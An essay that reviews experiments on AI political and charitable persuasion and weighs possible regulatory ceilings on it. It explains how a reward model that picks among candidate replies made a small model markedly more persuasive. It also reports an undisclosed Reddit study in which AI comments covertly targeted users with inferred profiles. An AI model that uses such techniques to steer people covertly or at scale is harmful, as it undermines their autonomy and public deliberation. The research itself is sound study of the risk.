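In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on choices people often feel strongly about. They ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and the researchers randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for one of the two (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the participant's views. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

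*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the conversations lasted about six minutes. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. Polskie Radio reports that these shifts were about four times as large as those earlier experiments found for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

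In Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposing voters by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author on the study, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten participants there switched when asked how they would vote that day.

Canadians who talked with an AI supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than those who talked with an AI supporting his opponent, Pierre Poilievre. This is the gap between two groups that AIs had pushed in opposite directions. Support for Carney rose by 5.0 points after the conversations that favored him. The equivalent rise for Poilievre was 7.2 points when the AI was free to use facts and evidence. In the United States, the rises were only 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

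Familiarity may explain some of the difference between countries, since most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift occurred among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics. If people are easier to persuade on questions they have thought about less, citizens deliberating about their society's distant future would be unusually easy to sway, because few of them have settled views about it.

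In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the journal's referees questioned how far the results would apply to real campaigns. One points out that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that the researchers did not observe actual votes. Another notes that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded almost nothing. The referees were reviewing a version that covered only the United States. Later results on stated vote choice partly answer the objection about small shifts, but not the first referee's objections.

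Lin and colleagues also did not test human persuaders themselves. They compared their AI with advertisements that other researchers had tested on different people in different years. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. All three had worked on the study of campaign videos that supplied nearly half of the participants in the meta-analysis, and they used newer models to repeat that study's comparison.

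In a randomized experiment in August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a human advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the lower fee state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the question with one of four AI models, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The human video raised the share of participants who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points over the control group, and the AI models raised it by an average of 20.3 points. These figures are based on how many people supported the policy afterwards, so they are not comparable with average movements on a 100-point scale.

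The researchers had planned the same comparison for arguments against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. They instead used the result from their earlier study, giving more weight to the participants who most resembled the new ones. This put the video's effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for AI. This comparison is weaker evidence than the immigration result, although AI was more persuasive in both.

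A second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models and included no human persuader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. When the researchers told the models to persuade by giving information, Claude's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. A comparison between AI and people can therefore depend heavily on which model the researchers choose and what they tell it to do.

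The campaign videos were also a weak comparison. In the first experiment, a typical conversation included about 600 words from the AI and let the participant raise objections, while the video was over within a minute and wasn't interactive. The results show that a chatbot can be more persuasive than an advertisement, but a human campaigner who had the same conversation might also have done much better than the video.

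### Tournament winners, champions and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and AI hold the same kind of conversation and recruited much stronger human persuaders. The paper, which first appeared in June 2026 and was revised in November, covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The first three experiments measured changes in political opinion, and the last measured donations.

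In the opinion experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched the participant at random with a human persuader or an AI, without revealing which. The two chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers told all of them to rely on information.

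The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders:

- **Random laypeople.** These 132 people came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The top tenth earned a £10 bonus.
- **Tournament winners.** Before the main experiment, 1,154 Prolific workers competed over three weeks and four elimination rounds to change other people's minds. The researchers invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI, and 87 took part.
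- **Elite debaters.** All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they included 4 world champions and 11 continental champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for, and every other group had to use the proposals they chose.
- **Professional canvassers.** These 19 people worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

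The experts had financial incentives to be persuasive. In each expert group, the best four persuaders won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters also received a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI's, so someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50. The table gives Hackenburg and colleagues' results in points on the 100-point scale.

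| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect over control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

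AI moved people by about 13 points, and its lead over any of the human groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. It led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

The human persuaders were free to use stories and sympathy, which might suit people better, as well as fact-heavy argument, which might suit AI better. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. AI's lead over them in those conversations was still 6.0 points. AI also used fewer words such as "completely" than the human persuaders did, so its lead did not come from sounding more certain, the explanation that the quiz study had suggested.

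The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up with the AI by bringing 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation.

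After coaching, the debaters' average effect rose to 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the improvement of about 1 point could have been due to chance. AI's lead over them in the same round of the study narrowed from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The lead of 4.6 in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it uses AI's average over all three opinion experiments.) AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

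Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, since an average can hide an exceptional individual. Most persuaders had held fewer than 20 conversations, so luck could make some look much better than they were. To allow for this, the researchers moved each estimate towards the average of that person's group. After this adjustment, the best individual scored 9.9 points, 4 points below AI. Without it, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16 such results if every persuader were as good as AI.

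AI outperformed the best human group by about 4 points, so if persuasion has a natural limit, the best people in these conversations had not reached it. Human skill still made surprisingly little difference, with only 5 points separating random laypeople from coached debating champions. That small gap is what one would expect if the limit were low and listeners' resistance soon stopped even gifted persuaders.

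### Persuading people to give money

People often express an opinion without acting on it. Earlier research had found that conversations full of information work well for changing opinions but do less to get people to take political action. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with an AI about another subject. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

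The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants who talked with Claude were more likely to give, donated more when they did, and rated Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

Claude was more than three times as effective as the canvassers, though this multiple is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The estimated difference of 14.7 pence is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. This experiment is particularly good evidence because the canvassers chose their cause, had experience raising money for it and were paid £140 an hour, although they were not talking to people in their usual way.

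### What the comparisons leave out

The canvassers and everyone else who talked with participants in these experiments had to type. To keep out AI-written text, Hackenburg and colleagues also stopped people from pasting in prepared answers, which may have slowed their replies. In a face-to-face meeting, a persuader's manner, rapport with the listener and position in the community may count for more, and speech is too slow for anyone, including an AI, to deliver 300 words in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent evidence that these advantages may be limited. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and high-quality listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither finding comes from a face-to-face comparison between a person and an AI.

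The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with, so AI's lead over them may not extend to people whom the listener already trusts. Messages between friends can be unusually effective, and a resident deciding about the car ban might care more about the opinion of her doctor or an old friend than about anything a champion debater could write. But the AI was a stranger too, so these experiments cannot show how persuasive an advisor becomes once a listener trusts it. The quiz study suggests that familiarity can also reduce an AI's influence, but it followed people for only ten questions.

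The participants had little at stake. They changed a rating, said how they would vote or gave away part of a £1 bonus they had just received. A person deciding whether to give up a job or support an irreversible change to the constitution would probably take longer, ask other people and look for reasons to refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues list large donations and actual votes among the outcomes that still need testing. In their follow-up, most of the change in opinion had faded within months.

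The choice of human opponents is also a reason for doubt. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than debaters and canvassers, and some of them work on the same person for weeks. This may be why Linch, who defines persuasion broadly enough to include such work, tentatively places current AI below the median professional. In typed conversations between strangers, AI is now more persuasive than the professionals researchers have tested. If a human-level ceiling allowed models like these, it would already allow advisors that out-argue champion debaters in that setting.

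In most of the experiments, participants heard from only one persuader. In a public deliberation they would normally hear from several, and a strong case might lose much of its effect once someone answered it. The Oxford-style debates included both sides, and the AI won only about half of them. How much of that result was due to the opposition is unclear, because the debates also used an older model and asked raters to pick a winner. A direct test would have a human expert reply to the AI in front of the same listener, and then measure what the listener believed.

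## Whether limiting general ability limits persuasion

AI is now more persuasive than debating champions in typed conversation. Whether limiting its general ability would have prevented this depends on where its persuasiveness comes from.

A limit on training computation mostly affects pre-training, which is one of several steps that can make a chatbot more or less persuasive. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and the computation needed grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Whoever deploys the chatbot adds a prompt, or written instructions, such as "argue for the car ban and rely on facts". During the conversation, software can also use the model to generate several candidate replies and send only one.

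### Bigger models and better-trained ones

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied all of these steps in three experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 AI models. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

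GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation. In an earlier study that Bocconi University describes, small models could match humans with a single message. Single messages give a larger or better-trained model little opportunity to show an advantage, so they are a poor guide to how persuasive an advisor could become.

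To isolate the effect of size, the researchers took open models, which anyone can download and modify, and gave them all the same conversational training. Among these models, each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.8 points. The figure across all models, including commercial ones, was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.1. The fitted line is

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computation ÷ old computation),

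so a model with a hundred times the training computation should be about 3.2 points more persuasive. Size does matter, then, and a ceiling on it would hold persuasion back somewhat.

Among the commercial models alone, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. The table shows four of these models, which Hackenburg and colleagues tested in the same experiment. The computation figures are outside estimates because the companies do not publish them.

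| Model | Training computation (10²⁴ operations) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | about 38 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 210 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | about 464 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | about 38 | 8.6 |

The most and least persuasive of the four are versions of the same model. They were released seven months apart and differ in post-training but not in scale, according to *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in training computation, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to gain that much from scale alone.

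This comparison shows that a cap on training computation can fail to prevent a large rise in persuasiveness. A cap on general ability might still have prevented this one, because the update may have made GPT-4o better at many kinds of work. OpenAI did not publish everything it changed between the two versions.

### Picking the most persuasive reply

A cleaner test used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. With 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), it is small enough to run on a good laptop. The researchers tried two ways of making it more persuasive. The first was to train it further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this made no detectable difference.

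The other method was to help the small model choose its replies. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a listener's opinion would move, given everything said so far. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. If a resident said she was worried about local shops, for example, one candidate might cite the takings of shops on a pedestrian street and another might talk about children's safety.

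The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much computation. Using a reward model to pick replies added an average of 2.3 points across the small model and a much larger Llama model. It added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

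The small model's general ability cannot explain this gain, because the model did not change. It could have written any of the chosen replies without help. Its scores on a mathematics or programming test would have been the same before and after, while its effect on listeners grew by half.

The complete system still relied on a very large model, because the reward model that judged the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems in this way. That is plausible, since picking a good reply may take less ability than writing one, but they did not test a small reward model. Their method may also understate how persuasive such systems can be. All the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy, so the reward model had less varied replies to choose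 from than if it could also have switched between strategies.

### Facts, and how many of them

The researchers also tested different prompts, including instructions to tell stories, to fit the case to the listener's moral values, to draw out the listener's views before arguing, and simply to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective prompt was to provide facts and evidence, which had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the listener's views first were both less effective than that simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to personal information added less than half a point on average.

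This result led the researchers to count fact-checkable claims. Software extracted 466,769 of them from more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the whole study, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. The settings that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

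Using a reward model to pick replies made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, those claims would account for about a third of a point. The reward model must also have selected for something else, such as which fact the AI mentioned or how directly it answered an objection.

The correlation also doesn't establish that more facts cause more persuasion, because an instruction to use facts changes other things too. It may make the AI write at greater length, stay on the subject, or sound more like an expert. Testing whether the number of facts is what persuades required reducing that number.

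### Holding AI to human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI's speed and reply length in one of their 2026 experiments with expert persuaders. In the first experiment, debaters typed replies averaging 54 words and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second, the researchers added a version of the AI with targets of 92 seconds and 51 words per reply.

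The delay was easy to impose, but the models were bad at keeping to a length. Some ran over and others fell short. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, using the formula

ℓ = (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p),

where E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already complete. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words after a quarter of its conversations and the goal is 51. Its target for the rest is (51 − 0.25 × 60) ÷ 0.75, or 48 words. By the end, replies averaged 55 words.

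At human speed and length, the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much, and they found the slower AI more human.

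This is strong evidence that throughput gave the AI its edge. The researchers assigned listeners at random and used the same models on the same issues, so the limit on length and speed must have caused the drop. The claim count also fits a pattern across 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI, in which the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so an increase from 5 claims to 10 went with about as large a gain as an increase from 20 to 40. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than word count did.

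The evidence that the claims themselves persuade people is weaker. The slowed-down AI gave shorter replies and took longer to send them, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of length and speed. People may lose interest when they wait a minute and a half for each short reply. Shorter replies also leave less room to explain and to answer objections. Long, instant messages may also give people little chance to think of counterarguments, in which case the claims might not be what persuades them.

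The comparison with the debaters gives another reason to doubt that persuasion depends only on the number of claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, which brought the debaters' total to only four or five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the slowed-down AI in their statistical model, human persuaders did 1.4 points better than their claim counts predicted, although that gap could be due to chance. The debaters may have chosen better arguments or put them more skillfully.

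Even if claims are the cause, they could work in several ways, and the data do not show which. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. The difference matters for public deliberation. A resident who hears 37 claims about the car ban and finds the two that matter to her has learned something, but if she is merely impressed by the number, an advisor could win her over with padding.

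### Four places to put a ceiling

Suppose a government wants to keep AI advisors from being more persuasive than skilled people, and a campaign group offers residents a free advisor that argues for the car ban. The advisor uses Llama-3.1-8B to write replies and a reward model to choose among them.

**A ceiling on training computation** would probably still allow Llama-3.1-8B, which took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations to train. The European Union's AI Act, which uses training computation to identify the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁵, about 13 times higher. A cap at that level could rule out the GPT-4o reward model, which took nearly four times the permitted amount, but not a smaller one that performed almost as well. Aguirre would also limit the computation that developers use to run AI, but generating 12 replies with an 8-billion-parameter model takes less than a quarter of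 the computation that the largest Llama needs to generate one. A training ceiling would limit the slow gain from size, which is 1.6 points for every tenfold increase. Its practical advantage is that a regulator can apply it before a model exists, because large training runs need many chips.

A ceiling on general ability would also fail to cover the campaign's advisor, because picking its replies would not raise its scores on exams in law, mathematics or programming. An ordinary exam would not show that a model can produce 294 words of relevant argument in under a second, since examiners look mainly at whether answers are right.

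Limiting general ability might do more against forms of persuasion that these experiments didn't test. Binder's dealmaker has to work out what hundreds of people want and find trades that suit them all. An advisor that spent months managing what a politician reads would need to plan and to understand office politics. Both tasks probably depend on general ability much more than a 14-minute conversation about a policy does. The experiments therefore show only that limiting general ability would leave one already effective kind of persuasion largely untouched.

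**A limit on output speed** would apply to the campaign's advisor however its makers had trained it. If it could send only 50 words every 90 seconds, it could make far fewer claims. But picking replies added very few claims, so some of the benefit of doing so might remain. Even under the limit, a capable advisor would be as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and a campaign could still use it to talk to every voter at once.

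The limit would make honest advisors much less useful. A resident who asked for a summary of all ten studies on car bans and shops would get it in pieces, with a wait between them. A government could apply the limit only to advisors that argue for one side, but then someone would have to decide which advisors those were. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the limit.

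Of the four, only **a ceiling on measured persuasive effect** targets persuasion directly. A regulator would run an experiment like those above and refuse to approve any advisor that moved people by more than, say, 8 points. The small model would pass on its own, at about 6 points, but fail with the reward model, at about 9.

Such tests would have to be large. With the standard deviation of 25 points assumed earlier, a margin of error of ±1 point requires about 4,800 people in each group. The tests would also have to cover many ways of using the same model, because a developer could get approval for an advisor with a mild prompt and then change the instructions. In the Levers experiments, the average condition had an effect of 9.4 points, but the effect was 15.9 points in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training.

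Studies that measure persuasion also produce data for increasing it, because someone could train a reward model on transcripts that record how much each listener's views changed. Hackenburg and colleagues have released only 24 example transcripts from their 2026 study, partly for this reason.

More basically, the agreement scale cannot distinguish informing people from steering them. A cap could therefore block an advisor that moved people 20 points by correcting a widespread mistake about air pollution, and approve one that moved them 4 points by leaving out the cost of deliveries. The test also covers only one conversation, so it could not detect an advisor that nudged its users every day or relied on trust earned over years.

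A test of persuasive effect would be the most useful of the four for advisors that millions of people consult, as long as the regulator repeated it whenever the developer changed the post-training or the prompt. Accuracy and balance would need separate checks. A limit on computation could support the test by slowing the growth of the largest models, but could not replace it.

### How developers and regulators treat persuasion

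No major developer or regulator has adopted a numerical limit of this kind, and the leading companies disagree about whether to test for persuasion before release.

In 2023, OpenAI included persuasion among the four dangers tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. It rated each danger on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI took persuasion off the list in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk under the framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

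The blogger thezvi criticizes the decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and is unconvinced by OpenAI's explanation that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk.

OpenAI's criteria suit a sudden disaster better than a gradual change in opinion. Persuasion can be measured, at least in single conversations, but it is rarely instantaneous. Whether its effects can be remedied depends on what people do once persuaded. A society can correct a mistaken vote on a car ban at the next election, but it may have no way to correct an irreversible choice made at the end of a reflection period.

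OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its published policies to comply with European and Californian law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The company sets three tiers of severity for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring models after release often works better against manipulation than testing them beforehand.

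Monitoring may well expose a covert campaign that runs thousands of accounts. It is less suited to detecting an advisor whose ordinary answers all lean the same way, because no single conversation would look like abuse. It also cannot cover copies of an open model that people run on their own machines.

Google, by contrast, has added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in September 2025, and Google kept it in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The threshold resembles a ceiling on measured effect, but it has no numerical value, and Google describes it as exploratory.

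Google could keep developing a model that reached the threshold, but before releasing it to the public, it would have to add safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk was acceptable. In judging that risk, it may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, arguing that manipulation causes harm slowly and that society can defend itself in other ways.

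To inform the threshold, Google DeepMind (2026) tests how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries. Some participants talk with an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, others talk with an AI given no such explicit instructions, and a comparison group uses no AI. The second condition is especially relevant to advisors, since most people who consult one will not be talking to a system told to manipulate them.

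Google's process for deciding when to retest a model may miss gains in persuasion. After each round of post-training, Google checks whether the model has changed enough to need a new assessment, based partly on its size and its scores on general tests. An update that made a model much more persuasive but no better at anything else might not stand out on those measures. Google can run lighter versions of its specific risk tests at that stage, which would help if they included manipulation, but the framework does not require them.

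The European Union's rules have the most legal force. Its AI Act places extra duties on makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines this as strategically distorting behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision makers through persuasion, deception or personalized messages. It highlights long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

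In some respects, the code fits the experimental evidence well. It requires developers to assess different fine-tuned versions of a model, so a change in post-training would not automatically be missed. Its list of possible sources of risk includes a model's ability to persuade, its speed, how many copies can run in parallel and how many people use it. However, developers must define their own levels of acceptable risk, and the code does not specify how many points of persuasion would be too many.

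Coverage also depends on training computation. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which would include both versions of GPT-4o but not Llama-3.1-8B. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter have criticized this threshold because they expect hundreds of models to cross it within a few years, when they had only 5 to 15 companies in mind. They want the Commission to consider thresholds based on what models can do. For persuasion, such a threshold could also extend coverage to a small model tuned to change minds. That would require changing the code, which treats a risk as systemic only if it arises from capabilities that match those of the most advanced models.

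## What knowing the listener adds

An advisor that knows a few facts about a listener, such as her age, education and politics, seems only slightly more persuasive than one that knows nothing about her. Years of private conversation would tell it far more, but no experiment has tested how much that would help it persuade. The existing evidence comes from short conversations between strangers, an undisclosed experiment on Reddit, and a few longer studies that measured closeness and reliance rather than changes of opinion. Even short tests are fairly rare, and only one study in Hölbling and colleagues' review explicitly used personalization.

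### Six facts about an opponent

The best-known evidence that personal details help with persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people in the United States each spent about ten minutes debating a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers assigned sides at random, so some people had to defend a position they didn't hold. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to choose more persuasive arguments.

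Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table compares three kinds of opponent with a human who had no personal details about the participant. It gives the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
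| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so raising the odds by 81.2% raises the probability by less than 81.2%. Suppose a participant who debates a human has a 40% chance of ending up on the opponent's side of the scale. The odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.21, which converts back to a probability of 1.21 ÷ (1 + 1.21), or 55%, an increase of 15 percentage points. A 10% chance would rise only to 17%.

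Salvi and colleagues also express the result as GPT-4 being more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This restates the same finding, since 1.812 ÷ 2.812 is 0.644. It excludes ties, which may be common on a five-step scale. If 40% of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 39% of all comparisons and less persuasive in about 21%. The 64.4% is not the share of participants whom GPT-4 persuaded.

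Both numbers compare an AI that had personal details with a human who didn't, so they don't isolate the value of the details. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. They now estimate that the details raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, and advise caution about crediting personalization for GPT-4's success.

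GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without details about the listener. The researchers suspect that it used the details to decide which issues to raise. Human opponents gained nothing detectable from the same information, though they had only a few minutes to read it and decide how to use it.

### Half a point in a much larger study

The Levers experiments, with almost 77,000 participants, gave a far more precise answer. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing the AI's arguments:

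- They added the participant's starting opinion and her written reasons for it to the AI's prompt.
- They trained models on conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further items, including her party, her ideology and how important she considered the issue.
- They gave the same information to a reward model, which then picked the reply it expected to move that particular person most.

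Across all three, personalization added an average of 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The benefit is probably real, but less than a fifth of the gain from telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence.

This result and the 81% figure are closer than they look. The Levers experiments compared AI with and without personal information, so the figure to set beside theirs is the 48.7%. A standard approximation converts it into standard deviations:

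ln(1.487) × √3 ÷ π ≈ 0.22

With a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a gain of about 5.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 11 points, which includes the Levers estimate of 0.43. The debate study had only 150 debates for each kind of opponent. Comparing two groups of 150 people would give a margin of error of about ±6 points, so a study of that size could not detect a half-point effect.

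The experiments also measured opinion differently. Someone who becomes slightly less certain may give the same answer as before on a five-step scale, while a 100-point scale records the change. The debaters also spent ten minutes defending a side, which tended to push them further towards it, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with personal details. Participants in the Levers experiments discussed an issue without having to defend an assigned side.

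Personal details may also be more useful when a persuader has little space. In the debates, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument mattered. An AI that can make 25 claims in a conversation can cover most of the arguments a listener might care about, and she will often tell it which ones matter to her. If this explains the smaller effect, limiting an AI's output speed would make personal knowledge more valuable, though nobody has tested this.

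Accuracy matters too. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of persuasive dialogues, tested ten AI models. Giving them a complete and correct profile of the client they were trying to persuade raised their scores for persuasive effect by an average of 18%, while inaccurate profiles made little difference. Benchmark scores do not translate into points of human opinion, but these results suggest that more complete information could help more than a few facts do. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of appeals for donations, found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

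### Undisclosed persuaders on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalization on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the forum's moderators learned of it only after it ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and the study's leader received a formal warning.

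*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its results, describes three kinds of AI comment. For generic comments, the AI saw only the post. For personalized comments, it also had the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another AI had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas. Generic comments earned a delta 17% of the time and personalized ones 18%, compared with 9% for the model trained on past comments and 3% for human commenters.

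The difference between personalized and generic comments is about 1 percentage point. The results cover 478 posts. If these were split about equally among the three kinds of comment, the margin of error on the difference is about ±8 points, so personalization could have helped noticeably, done nothing or done some harm.

Other features of the study further weaken the comparison. Some of the guessed traits were probably wrong. The team commented on 1,061 posts but discarded more than half because they were later deleted, and a bad experience with a comment may have made some users more likely to delete their posts. For every post, the AI wrote 16 drafts and another AI chose the best. This selection may have improved the generic comments enough to hide some of the benefit of personal information. It also makes the human figure a poor comparison, since that figure covers ordinary comments by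 anyone who replied.

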